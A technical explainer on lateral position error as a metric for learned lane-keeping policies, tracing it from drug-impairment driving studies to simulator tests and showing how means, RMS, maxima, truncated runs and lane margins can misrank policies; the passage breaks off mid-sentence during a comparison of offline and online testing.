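# Lateral position error as a safety metric for lane-keeping policies: what it measures and what it misses

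## Lane-keeping policies and the distance from lane centre

In machine learning, a policy is any rule that maps what a system senses to what it does next. A lane-keeping policy is a learned controller that maps sensor input, usually camera images, to steering that should keep a car in its lane. It is normally a neural network that outputs one number for each image, either a steering angle or the curvature of the path the car should follow. Researchers test these policies in driving simulators and commonly score them by measuring how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. A lateral position error is a single figure that summarises these sideways distances over one or more test drives.

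A lane-keeping policy keeps the car in its lane. It does not pick a route, and often it does not control the speed. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), which compares four neural-network lane keepers, a conventional controller held the car at 20 km/h and the networks only steered. The task is narrow, but *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a paper on testing in simulators, cites a report by the US road-safety agency NHTSA that ranks off-road crashes from failed lane keeping first in cost, at $15 billion, and second in frequency.

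### Two ways to train a policy

One way is to copy recorded driving, a method that goes by the names imitation learning and behaviour cloning. A person drives a car with a camera behind the windscreen, and the recording pairs each image with the steering the person applied at that moment. Training then adjusts the network until its steering comes close to the person's. Innocenti, Lindén and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, look for the network parameters θ that minimise

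$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i-\pi_\theta(s_i)\big)^2$$

where $s_i$ is an image, $a_i$ the human's steering for it, $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ the network's steering, and N the number of pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the steering error for that image.

Recordings of competent drivers hardly ever show a car in the wrong place. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA therefore added images that showed the car shifted sideways or rotated, some from two extra cameras and some from warped pictures. They paired each image with steering that would bring the car back in two seconds. They wrote that without such examples the car would slowly drift off the road. That claim may be too strong, because Innocenti and colleagues added no such examples and their policy still seemed to recover when they knocked the simulated car out of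 line with the road.

The other way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, which needs no recorded answers. The policy drives, nearly always in a simulator, and after each step receives a reward, a number that the designer's formula computes from what just happened. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward over a drive. Designers often subtract a penalty for distance from the lane centre, so the same quantity can serve as both training signal and test score. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025), which trains policies by reinforcement learning for snowy, low-friction roads, ranks them by their lateral deviation over 50 randomly generated routes.

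### What happens in a simulator

The easiest way to check a trained policy is an open-loop test, which feeds it recorded images and compares its steering with the recorded steering. The policy doesn't control a car in this test. In a closed-loop test, the policy's steering affects which images it receives next, so small errors can accumulate. For example, a car that points one degree away from the direction of the lane at 72 km/h drifts sideways at 35 centimetres a second. An open-loop test doesn't show this drift because the next image still comes from the recording, taken from where the human driver had the car.

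A simulator closes the loop by repeating a short cycle. It renders the camera image for the car's current position, and the policy turns that image into a steering command. A model of the vehicle's motion then calculates the car's position and heading a fraction of a second later, and the program logs the new state and renders the next image. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) ran this cycle 20 times per simulated second. A run is one simulated drive, from its start until it finishes or something stops it.

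Four simulators recur in this literature:

- CARLA is an open-source program that renders cities, highways and rural roads with traffic and weather, and CARLA's documentation lists closed-loop testing of complete driving systems among its uses; the paper that introduced it, *CARLA* (2017), already tested one network trained by imitation and another trained by reinforcement learning.
- The Udacity simulator, from the online-teaching company of that name, is much simpler, with a single car on a few closed circuits.
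- BeamNG, which grew out of a driving game, treats the car as a mesh of masses and springs that can bend and break.
- IPG CarMaker is a commercial program that car manufacturers use to simulate vehicle dynamics and driver-assistance systems.

### Measuring the offset

The lateral offset is the sideways distance between the centre of the car and the lane centre line at one moment. Robotics papers call this distance cross-track error when they measure it from a planned path. Both calculations need a reference line, which the tester treats as the lane centre. In a simulator, this line is usually a chain of points along the lane called waypoints.

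*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* sets out the geometry for CARLA. Take the waypoint nearest to the car and the one after it. Let **w** be the vector from the first waypoint to the car, and θ the angle between **w** and the line from the first waypoint to the second. The cross-track error is then

$$c_e=\lVert \mathbf{w}\rVert\,\sin\theta .$$

Suppose the next waypoint lies 5 metres due east of the first, and the car is 1.2 metres east and 0.5 metres north of the first. The length of **w** is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 metres, the angle is 22.6 degrees, and its sine is 0.385. The offset is 1.3 × 0.385 = 0.5 metres, which excludes the 1.2 metres of forward progress, as it should.

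The sign of θ shows which side of the path the car is on. With angles counted anticlockwise, the car in the example is to the left of the path and has an offset of +0.5 metres, while a car the same distance to the right has an offset of −0.5 metres. This convention is reversed in CARLA, where the coordinates are mirrored and the same formula makes the right side positive. Many scores ignore the sign and use only the size of the offset. For example, the four controllers in the 2022 study had to keep their offset between −2.25 and 2.25 metres.

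How large a car's offset can be before it leaves the lane depends on its lane margin, the distance between the side of a centred car and the lane edge. The margin equals half the lane width minus half the car width. A car 2 metres wide in a 3.75-metre lane has a margin of 0.875 metres, so at an offset of 0.5 metres its nearer side is 0.375 metres from the edge. A lane departure occurs when any part of the car crosses the edge. This can happen slightly before the offset reaches the margin if the car is at an angle, because its corners stick out.

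### A measure of drowsy and drugged drivers

Researchers used distance from lane centre to assess human drivers before it was used to assess software. In *Diazepam Impairs Lateral Position Control in Highway Driving*, O'Hanlon, Haak and colleagues (1982) had nine expert drivers drive an instrumented car on a highway at night. The drivers' position in the lane varied more after they took 10 milligrams of diazepam, a sedative.

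Researchers in the Netherlands made a standard test of the idea during the 1980s. As Verster and Mets (2009), in *Psychoactive Medication and Traffic Safety*, describe it, the subject drives 100 kilometres of public highway in normal traffic, at a constant speed and with a steady position in the slower lane. A camera on the roof tracks the distance to the road marking, and a driving instructor sits alongside with a second set of pedals. The main result is the standard deviation of lateral position, or SDLP:

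$$\text{SDLP}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the car's lateral position at reading t and $\bar y$ is the driver's own average position. SDLP therefore measures weaving, so a driver who holds a perfectly steady line 30 centimetres left of centre scores zero.

Crashes are the outcome people care about, but researchers measure weaving partly because they can't run a randomised trial with crashes as the outcome. The FDA's *Evaluating Drug Effects on the Ability to Operate a Motor Vehicle* (2017) calls such a trial unethical. Weaving can also be compared with the effects of alcohol, which people understand. In an early calibration study, drivers with 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood, the legal limit in most European countries, weaved 2.4 centimetres more than when sober, and drug researchers adopted that figure as their threshold for impairment. *A pooled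 analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) combined nine later studies with 182 drivers and found a similar rise of 2.5 centimetres, from 19.6 to 22.1. Of those drivers, 86 got worse by more than the threshold and four got better by as much.

SDLP also changes little on retest, and a drug's effect on it does not depend on how much the driver weaves when sober, according to Verster and Roth (2011) in *Standard operation procedures for conducting the on-the-road driving test*. SDLP rises with tiredness as well as drink. *Validating lane drifts as a predictive measure* (Vinckenbosch, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2020) pooled data from 11 studies, in which sleep deprivation increased SDLP by 3.4 centimetres and 20 milligrams of the sleeping drug zolpidem increased it by 9.9 centimetres.

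The evidence on distraction is more mixed. *What is the difference between perceived and actual risk of distracted driving?* found that drivers on a real highway strayed more in their lane than undistracted drivers when they had to judge the speed and distance of a vehicle behind them, but slightly less when they were holding a conversation. The review *Gaze and Eye Tracking* reports several studies that link visual distraction to more variable lane position and one that found no significant difference.

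Even specialists acknowledge that the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) has limits. According to the FDA guidance, holding a lane position on a monotonous drive may be far less informative about executive functions, such as deciding whether to go or stop. Vinckenbosch and colleagues relay the objection that weaving is only indirectly linked to crash risk, and that brief inattention may matter more.

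Lateral position was already widely used in research on human drivers when software engineers began looking for ways to grade automated driving. In 2021 Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, surveyed 281 papers on the quality of human driving and counted 784 uses of 126 metrics, some of which they later compared with people's ratings of simulated driving. Lateral position appeared 61 times as a raw measurement. Its standard deviation, which measures how much the car weaves, appeared in 90 papers, more than any other summary statistic in the survey; mean speed came next with 52. The mean of lateral position appeared in 27 papers, its root mean square error in four, and its maximum, which measures how far out the car got at its worst, in only two.

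### The measure passes to learned policies

Unlike a human subject, a lane-keeping policy has an assigned target, the lane centre, so distance from that target makes sense as an error. Early evaluations of learned policies had no equivalent of the alcohol threshold, so researchers had to choose their limits by judgement.

Bojarski and colleagues chose one metre. Their simulator replayed video from a human-driven car and warped each frame to show what the camera would have recorded had the network been steering. Since human drivers wander too, the team marked the lane centre by hand for every frame. Whenever the simulated car got more than one metre from that centre, the program counted a virtual human intervention and put the car back. Each intervention cost a notional six seconds, and the score was

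$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{\text{interventions}\times 6\text{ s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right)\times 100\% .$$

The simulator counts each intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. The test routes covered about 100 miles of roads in New Jersey. On real roads, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns, and reported about 98% for a typical drive. Under the simulator's formula, 98% would mean one intervention every five minutes.

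The one-metre limit is loose enough for a car to cross the lane line before an intervention. A standard US highway lane is 3.66 metres wide, so a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.88 metres of margin on each side when centred. It would already be 12 centimetres over the line when the intervention came. Offsets below the limit don't lower the score, so a policy that drove 90 centimetres from centre for the whole route would score 100%.

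Innocenti and colleagues, who worked with data from Volvo Cars and included researchers at the driver-assistance firm Zenuity, used more of the information in the offset. They trained on about 1.4 million pairs of images and steering actions, then ran the policy in CarMaker on copies of two real Swedish routes, some 84 kilometres in all, with lanes 3.75 metres wide and a car of about 2 metres. They measured the distance d from the side of the car to the lane marking. Their penalty is 1 once the car is over the marking, 0 when d exceeds a chosen width w, and in between

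$$e_\beta(d)=(\beta w)^{d/w}-\beta d ,$$

where β sets how steeply the penalty climbs as the marking gets closer. They called that choice subjective.

The policy kept the car roughly half a metre clear of either marking 95% of the time, which puts the centre of the car within about 37 centimetres of the lane centre. With w set to 0.4 metres, the team judged its position good about 99% of the time and attributed the rest to corner cutting in sharper turns. They also compared the policy with an ideal driver that followed the exact lane centre at the same speeds. On their discomfort scale, the ideal driver was almost five times as comfortable in terms of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The policy processed each image without considering its previous decision, so its steering changed abruptly even while the car stayed well inside its lane.

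Papers still report the offset from lane centre. For example, *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a mean lateral deviation of 0.63 metres for its driving agent over three runs on a 378-metre stretch of moderate curves in CARLA.

Much of the appeal of lateral position error is that it is easy to measure in a simulator. To record lane position on a real road, *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving* needed a modified Volkswagen, a GPS sensor on the roof, a Mobileye camera system and an instructor in the passenger seat. A simulator already holds the coordinates of the car and the lane, so computing the offset takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The metric also gives a value at every step. Ten minutes at 20 steps a second produce 12,000 values even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a crash count cannot distinguish between two policies that both finish the route without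 crashing. The values are in metres, so they can be compared directly with the lane margin. They contain no sensor noise and are exact with respect to the reference line, though people can dispute where that line should run. A reference line made of straight segments also only approximates a bend. With waypoints 5 metres apart on a curve of 20 metres' radius, it passes up to 16 centimetres inside the true centre.

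## How a run's offsets become one score

A run can produce thousands of lateral offsets. To compare policies, a tester has to reduce them to one number or a few, and two reasonable ways of doing this can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

### Five summaries

Write $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the offsets at equally spaced moments, with a plus or minus sign for the side. The mean absolute offset is

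$$\text{mean absolute offset}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t| .$$

The score is the mean of the absolute offsets, because otherwise offsets to the left of centre would cancel offsets to the right. Each centimetre counts equally, whether the car is near the centre or near the line. Two seconds at 1.20 metres from centre add as much to the score as 24 seconds at 0.10 metres, though only the first is likely to put a car over the line.

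The root mean square (RMS) squares each offset before averaging:

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}y_t^2} .$$

Squaring the offsets before averaging gives large ones more weight. Two seconds at 1.20 metres then count as much as 288 seconds at 0.10 metres. The score is still an average, however, so enough driving with small offsets will reduce the effect of the large ones.

The standard deviation (SD) measures only weaving. It is the SDLP used in the drug studies, except that here it divides by n instead of n − 1 under the root. It is related to the root mean square (RMS) by $\text{RMS}^2=\bar y^2+\text{SD}^2$, where $\bar y$ is the car's average position. The RMS therefore combines steady displacement with weaving, and a reader can't tell from the RMS alone how much of each it contains.

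The maximum, $\max_t|y_t|$, is a single reading, so it doesn't show whether the car was that far out for a twentieth of a second or half the drive. One kink in the reference line can set its value. It can't fall as a run goes on, so a fair comparison needs runs of equal length.

The time outside the lane is

$$T_{\text{out}}=\Delta t\times\#\{t:\ |y_t|>m\},$$

where Δt is the time between readings, # counts the readings that meet the condition, and m is the lane margin. Of the five, only this one refers to the edge of the lane. It is zero for a car that drives the whole route one centimetre inside the line, and it counts a second spent 5 centimetres over the line the same as a second spent 2 metres over.

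None of the five measures depends on the order of the readings. A car that swings from side to side once a minute can have the same scores on all five as a car that swings ten times a minute.

### Three cars in the same lane

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has a margin of 0.85 metres on each side. Three hypothetical cars of this width each drive parallel to the lane for 60 seconds. Car A stays 0.30 metres off centre throughout. Car B is 0.10 metres off centre for 58 seconds and 1.20 metres off centre for two seconds, always on the same side. Car C weaves in a sine wave between 0.30 metres left and right of centre.

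| Measure | Car A (steady) | Car B (one excursion) | Car C (weaving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute offset | 0.30 m | 0.14 m | 0.19 m |
| Root mean square | 0.30 m | 0.24 m | 0.21 m |
| Standard deviation | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.21 m |
| Maximum | 0.30 m | 1.20 m | 0.30 m |
| Time outside the lane | 0 s | 2 s | 0 s |

Only car B leaves its lane, with its side 35 centimetres over the line, yet none of the three averages ranks it last. B has the lowest mean, C has the lowest root mean square and A has the lowest standard deviation. B also has a lower root mean square than A.

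Car B looks even better over a longer drive. If it makes the same two-second excursion once in ten minutes, its mean falls to 0.10 metres and its root mean square to 0.12. The maximum is still 1.20 metres and the time outside is still two seconds, but as a share of the run, that time falls from 3.3% to 0.3%.

Averages limit the share of time a car can spend outside the margin m. Every reading beyond m adds more than m² to the sum of squares, so that share can't exceed RMS²/m². For car B this limit is 8%, and the true share is 3.3%. The mean gives a looser limit of 16%. Neither limit can rule out a departure in a run of ordinary length, because a departure can be very short. Measures of tail risk, which average only the worst outcomes, fall between the mean and the maximum.

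### Lane margin depends on the vehicle and its heading

For a lane of width W and a vehicle of width w, the lane margin is W/2 − w/2 while the vehicle is parallel to the lane, and it shrinks when the vehicle points to one side. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, give the general formula for a vehicle of length L at an angle ψ to the lane. The distance from the vehicle's centre to its outermost corner, measured across the lane, is

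$$\frac{1}{2}\big(L\,|\sin\psi|+w\,|\cos\psi|\big),$$

and this takes the place of w/2. The length barely matters at small angles for a short car, but it matters a good deal for a truck. The table gives the margin for a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and for a truck 12 metres long and 2.55 metres wide.

| Lane width | Car, parallel | Car at 2° | Truck, parallel | Truck at 2° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
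| 3.0 m | 0.60 m | 0.52 m | 0.23 m | 0.02 m |
| 3.5 m | 0.85 m | 0.77 m | 0.48 m | 0.27 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.60 m | 1.52 m | 1.23 m | 1.02 m |

In a 3.5-metre lane, an offset of 0.60 metres leaves the car 25 centimetres inside the line and puts the truck about 12 centimetres over it, if both are parallel to the lane. In a 5-metre lane, both stay inside the lines at the same offset. Readers therefore can't judge safety well from a lateral position error in metres unless the tester also gives the lane width and the vehicle's dimensions.

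The measured error also depends on which point on the vehicle the tester tracks. For trucks, the *Collision Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Test Protocol* (2025) from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new vehicles for safety, measures error from the intended path at the centre of the front axle. At 1.43 degrees, the steepest angle in its lane-keeping tests, an axle 4.5 metres ahead of the truck's middle is 11 centimetres further out than the middle.

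### Where testers set the limit

Researchers have chosen very different limits for the offset. Bojarski and colleagues intervened at one metre. The 2022 CARLA study allowed 2.25 metres, which would put the middle of a car half a metre beyond the line of a 3.5-metre lane. The driving benchmark NAVSIM is stricter than both, and a car exceeds its limit by staying more than 0.5 metres off centre for two seconds.

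Official tests measure from the lane edge instead of the centre, which removes the need to adjust for vehicle width. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines the distance to lane edge as the gap between the outermost edge of the tyre and the inner side of the lane marking, or the edge of the road where that is the boundary. The value is negative once the tyre has crossed. For a vehicle parallel to its lane, this distance is roughly the lane margin minus the offset, or slightly more if the bodywork sticks out past the tyres. In that case, the body can cross the edge while the official distance is still positive.

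In Euro NCAP's road-edge test for cars, a robot or a driver steers the car towards grass or gravel at a sideways speed of 0.2 to 0.7 metres a second, then leaves the steering to the car's emergency lane-keeping system. To pass, the system must stop the car from going more than 0.1 metres past the edge, which allows only part of a front wheel off the road. The test lane is 3.5 to 3.7 metres wide, so for a 1.8-metre-wide car the limit is an offset of 0.95 to 1.05 metres from the lane centre. When the test includes an oncoming or overtaking vehicle, Euro NCAP replaces the distance limit with a requirement that the two vehicles do not touch.

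Euro NCAP's *HGV Assessment Protocol Crash Avoidance* (2025) allows trucks more room than cars, giving full points down to −0.30 metres, half points down to −0.50 and none beyond that. For the 2.55-metre truck in a 3.5-metre lane, those limits correspond to offsets of 0.78 and 0.98 metres. The extra tolerance may be because the trucks drift over painted lines with paved track on the other side, while the cars drift off the road. The truck protocol also gives a point if the system's correction does not carry the truck across the opposite line. Measuring only the first crossing would miss that kind of overcorrection.

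These limits are for a backup system that acts once, when the vehicle is about to leave its lane. The testers switch off any function that continuously centres the vehicle, as a lane-keeping policy does. A policy that regularly came within 10 centimetres of such a limit would drive badly even if it never failed the test.

The United Nations regulation on lane departure warnings, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2014), defines a visible lane marking as one that the driver can see directly while driving, which excludes, for example, a marking covered by snow. A simulator, however, can compute the distance to a snow-covered line as exactly as to one on dry asphalt.

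### Runs that stop early

Many testers end a run when the car leaves its lane or the road. This saves computing time, and what the car does afterwards is of little interest. However, stopping early also leaves the largest offsets out of the record.

Suppose car B's excursion comes at the end of its drive and the tester stops the run as the car crosses the line. If the car drifts outwards at half a metre a second, it takes 1.5 seconds to get from 0.10 to 0.85 metres. The mean for the shortened run is 0.11 metres, compared with 0.14 for the full record, so stopping early improves the score of the only car that failed.

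If a run stops when the car leaves the lane, its maximum offset is about equal to the lane margin, which still shows that the car failed but not how far it would have gone. Time outside the lane loses the most information because it is roughly one time step for every failed run, however serious the failure.

One example is Duckietown's *aido2-LF-sim-validation*, a simulated lane-following challenge for small robot cars on model roads. Its rules list four scores: the distance travelled along the lane, the survival time, the lateral deviation from the centre line, and the time spent outside the drivable zones, which includes driving in the wrong lane. Each score is a median over runs. The simulation ends a run when the car leaves the road or hits an obstacle, and otherwise after 15 seconds. The rules do not specify whether a run's lateral deviation is an average or a running total. If it is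 a total, ending a run early lowers it, because the car has less time to accumulate error.

*Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni, 2022) used these scores to compare several ways of learning from a demonstrator, with five runs per policy. One policy was trained with GAIL, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's driving from the demonstrator's. Its median survival time was 13.55 seconds out of a possible 15, so at least three of its five runs ended early. Its lateral deviation was 0.71, in unstated units. A policy trained with DAgger, in which the demonstrator corrects the policy on images from the policy's own driving, had the same deviation but a median survival time of the full 15 seconds. A behaviour-cloning policy also had a median of 15 seconds, but its deviation was 0.75, which is worse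 than the GAIL policy's even though most of the GAIL policy's runs ended early.

The lowest deviation, 0.35, came from a baseline that Lőrincz and colleagues describe as much slower than the others. It covered 3.97 road tiles, while the best policy covered 5.67. Staying near the centre is easier at low speed, so a tester needs to know how fast each policy drove, even when comparing only policies that finish.

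Medians can also hide failures. If two of five runs end in the first second and the other three finish, the median survival time is still 15 seconds. Duckietown's rules also call for a separate median for each score, so the survival time and lateral deviation in one row of results may come from different runs.

A tester can avoid most of this by reporting the error together with the share of runs that finish, by comparing policies only over the stretch of road that all of them drove, or by assigning an error to the undriven part. If car B left the lane after 30 seconds of a 60-second route and the tester scored the other 30 seconds at the lane margin of 0.85 metres, its mean would be about 0.48 metres, well above car A's 0.30. The tester has to choose the assigned error, though, and a different value could change the order of two policies that both fail sometimes.

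### Do the measures rank policies differently?

Some papers don't reduce a run's offsets to one score. In *BLIP-FusePPO*, for example, Hosseini Miangoleh, Jalal Aghdasian and Abdollahi (2025) trained a lane-keeping policy by reinforcement learning. Besides the camera image, the policy received laser distance readings, the correction suggested by a conventional controller, and a text description of the scene from BLIP, an image-captioning model. They tested it against two other learned methods over 100 drives each, with random starting positions and lane layouts. The lane was 5 metres wide. They measured offsets in pixels of the camera image and converted them at 2.1 centimetres per pixel.

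| Method | Root mean square | Standard deviation | RMS divided by lane width |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.242 m | 0.121 m | 0.0484 |
| VL-SAFE | 0.198 m | 0.099 m | 0.0396 |
| BLIP-FusePPO | 0.110 m | 0.055 m | 0.0220 |

The three columns rank the policies in the same order, but this is weaker evidence than three independent measures would give. The last column is the first divided by 5, so it must give the same ranking. The standard deviation is exactly half the root mean square in every row, which is odd for three separately trained policies, and the paper doesn't discuss it. If the offsets are signed, the identity from earlier implies that BLIP-FusePPO was between 5.5 and 9.5 centimetres to one side in an average drive. Being off centre would then account for at least as much of its error as weaving.

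An RMS of 11 centimetres is small compared with the 1.60-metre margin that a 1.8-metre car has on each side in a 5-metre lane. It would be a larger fraction of the margin in the narrower lane of an ordinary road, and dividing by lane width doesn't fully account for this because it ignores the vehicle's width. Hosseini Miangoleh and colleagues give no count of lane departures. In training, they ended a drive when the offset passed 85 pixels, or 1.81 metres at their conversion rate, which puts the side of a 1.8-metre car about 20 centimetres past the line. They don't report how often, if ever, a test drive got that far.

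Yang and colleagues report several measures that rank the tested systems in different orders. A conventional controller does the steering in their system, so it is not strictly a lane-keeping policy. The controller plans a short way ahead and revises its plan 20 times a second. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and outputs text, describes the road surface and visibility from the camera image, and the controller adjusts its limits on speed, braking and steering to match. They compared this system, VLM-CASE-MPC, with the same controller without those limits (Base MPC) and with limits permanently set for a dry road in good visibility (Fixed-Envelope MPC).

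A run counts as a success if the car completes the route in its lane or, in tests where a car ahead brakes hard, stops safely behind it. The minimum boundary clearance is the lane margin minus the largest offset in a run, averaged over runs. It is therefore another form of the maximum offset that accounts for vehicle and lane widths. It leaves out the car's heading, which the controller's own safety limits include. The mean lateral error is the absolute offset averaged within each run and then over runs. Each row below covers 18 runs in CARLA.

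| Test | Controller | Success rate | Minimum clearance | Mean lateral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, no car ahead | Base MPC | 33% | −0.07 m | 0.057 m |
| | Fixed-Envelope MPC | 33% | −0.14 m | 0.055 m |
| | VLM-CASE-MPC | 100% | 0.18 m | 0.197 m |
| Snow, car ahead brakes | Base MPC | 6% | 0.16 m | 0.058 m |
| | Fixed-Envelope MPC | 50% | 0.08 m | 0.045 m |
| | VLM-CASE-MPC | 100% | 0.71 m | 0.030 m |
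| Wet night, car ahead brakes | Base MPC | 50% | 0.73 m | 0.016 m |
| | Fixed-Envelope MPC | 94% | 0.60 m | 0.020 m |
| | VLM-CASE-MPC | 100% | 0.76 m | 0.008 m |

On snow with no car ahead, ranking the controllers by mean error almost exactly reverses their ranking by how often they stay in the lane. The two that left the lane in 12 of 18 runs have mean errors of under 6 centimetres, while the one that finished every run has a mean error of nearly 20 centimetres. Yang and colleagues attribute this to truncation, because a failed run ends when the car leaves the lane and its score comes mostly from the easy driving before that.

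Their other figures indicate roughly how much driving is missing. Base MPC failed 12 times at a rate of 1.67 failures per kilometre, which implies it drove about 7.2 kilometres. Eighteen complete runs would have covered 12.15. The six runs it finished account for 4.05 kilometres, so the 12 failed runs covered only about 3.1 of their 8.1 kilometres. Each of these short runs counts as much as a complete one because the offsets are first averaged within each run.

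Truncation may not explain the whole gap. On a wet road with no car ahead, all three controllers finished every run, and VLM-CASE-MPC still had a slightly larger mean error than Base MPC (3.2 centimetres against 2.6) and less clearance (0.65 metres against 0.70). VLM-CASE-MPC also slows down for bends on snow. If the error is averaged over time steps, this could raise its mean, because more of its readings come from the bends, where it is hardest to stay centred. Comparing the controllers over the same stretch of road, with errors weighted by distance, would separate these effects.

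When the car ahead brakes on snow, mean error and success rate rank the controllers in the same order, but clearance puts Base MPC ahead of Fixed-Envelope MPC. Averaging clearance over runs also hides failures. Fixed-Envelope MPC has a positive average of 8 centimetres although half its runs failed, because the runs with plenty of room outweigh those that ended outside the lane. Counting the runs with negative clearance would avoid this problem.

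On the wet night, Base MPC scored better than Fixed-Envelope MPC on both lateral measures, yet it failed in nine runs and Fixed-Envelope MPC failed in one. Truncation at the lane edge can't be the reason, because Base MPC's clearance averaged 0.73 metres and varied by only a few centimetres between runs, too little for any of them to have crossed the line. Its weakness was the distance to the car in front. At the most dangerous moment of a run, it was on average less than one second from a collision, compared with 4.8 seconds for VLM-CASE-MPC.

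## What a low lateral error is good evidence for

If every run finishes without a lane departure, a low lateral error is good evidence that a policy steers well along the lanes it was tested on. A persistent steering error moves the car sideways faster and faster, so even an error of a fraction of a degree soon produces a measurable offset. In an open-loop test, an error that small can easily look harmless.

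### How a steering error becomes an offset

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) wanted to prove mathematically that a network's steering stays within safe limits, so they first had to work out how large a steering error a car can tolerate. They used the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, neither of which slips sideways.

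Take a car driving at a constant speed v, centred in a straight lane and parallel to it. Its wheelbase, the distance between its axles, is L. Now let the steering be wrong by a constant angle d, in radians. The car turns at a rate of about vd/L, so after t seconds it points vdt/L away from the direction of the lane. Its sideways speed is v times that angle, or v²dt/L. Adding up the sideways speed over T seconds gives the offset:

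$$y=\frac{v^2T^2d}{2L}.$$

The product vT is the distance the car covers while the error lasts. If that distance doubles, the offset quadruples.

Ghalan and colleagues simulated a car in CARLA with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres, driving at 8.94 metres a second (20 mph) with a lane margin of 0.668 metres. If a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds, as they assumed, an error of 0.84 degrees at the front wheels uses up the whole margin. By then the car points 4.6 degrees away from the lane and is moving sideways at 72 centimetres a second. At 30 metres a second, a motorway speed, the car covers 56 metres in 1.85 seconds instead of 17, so an error of about 0.08 degrees uses up the margin.

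The table gives the steering error that uses up the same margin at other durations.

| Speed | Held for 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.85 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.94 m/s | 11.5° | 2.9° | 0.84° | 0.32° |
| 20 m/s | 2.3° | 0.58° | 0.17° | 0.06° |
| 30 m/s | 1.0° | 0.26° | 0.075° | 0.03° |

These figures are rough. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds to match the steering bias at which their cars began to leave the lane on one simulated highway. Using 1.5 seconds, roughly a human driver's reaction time to a surprise, raises the limit at 8.94 metres a second to 1.28 degrees. The right duration at 30 metres a second may differ again. Most real cars also turn less at motorway speed than the model predicts, because their tyres slip a little, so the true limit there is probably somewhat higher. But the margin of 0.668 metres applies to a car parallel to its lane. A car 4.5 metres long and angled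 4.6 degrees to its lane would already have a front corner about 18 centimetres over the line when its centre reached that offset.

The biggest simplification is assuming a constant error. A working policy detects the drift in the next few images and steers back. An error of 0.84 degrees that lasts for one 0.2-second control step moves the slower car less than a centimetre and leaves it pointing half a degree off, which later steps can correct. The offset in a closed-loop test therefore mostly reflects errors that the policy failed to correct in time. An average steering error doesn't separate these from errors that it corrected, because 100 bad images in a row count the same as 100 scattered over an hour. *LSM* (2024), a proposed safety metric for systems that detect lane lines, accounts for this difference by lowering the score only when a deviation exceeds a tolerance, which depends on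 the lane and vehicle widths, and persists over a minimum distance.

### Similar steering errors, different driving

Chen, Li and Huang (2018), in *Building an Autonomous Lane Keeping Simulator*, trained the same network design twice. One version learned only from recorded highway driving. The other also learned from images altered to show the car up to a metre off its path or turned by up to 6 degrees, paired with steering that would bring it back. They tested both versions on nearly an hour of other footage. Their closed-loop test used warped video, as Bojarski and colleagues' did, and counted a failure whenever the car was more than a metre from the human driver's path.

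| Measure | With altered images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error at the steering wheel | 0.304° | 0.312° |
| Standard deviation of that error | 1.60° | 1.20° |
| Failures | 9 | 98 |
| Mean offset while the network drove | 0.218 m | 0.267 m |

The two networks have almost equal mean steering errors, but one failed 11 times as often as the other. The network that failed less often has the larger standard deviation. Combining each mean with its standard deviation gives a root mean square steering error of 1.63 degrees for the network with nine failures and 1.24 degrees for the one with 98, so a developer who chose by that measure would have picked the wrong network.

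The formula helps explain how such small errors can matter. In this team's car, the front wheels turn about one degree for every 18 at the steering wheel, so a mean steering-wheel error of 0.31 degrees is only 0.017 degrees at the front wheels. If that error always pointed the same way, a car travelling at 30 metres a second would be a metre off its path in about 4.4 seconds, but the car might hardly leave its path if the error kept changing direction. The mean and standard deviation don't show which happened.

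The mean offset separates the two networks only slightly better than the mean steering error does. Chen and colleagues left out the six seconds after each failure, when the simulator treated the car as manually driven, so the worse network's score excludes nearly a fifth of the test. Most of the useful information is in the count of large offsets.

### How often the two kinds of test disagree

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares offline and online testing on three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. The networks came from a Udacity competition and were trained on real video. The team described driving scenes by 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and speed, and generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of attribute values. They ran the scenarios in PreScan, a commercial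 simulator.

Each network took both tests in every scenario. In the open-loop test, it passed if its mean steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, it passed if the car's maximum distance from the lane centre was below about one metre. This maximum was also the closed-loop score, capped at 1.5 metres.

The two results disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. For Chauffeur, every disagreement ran the same way:

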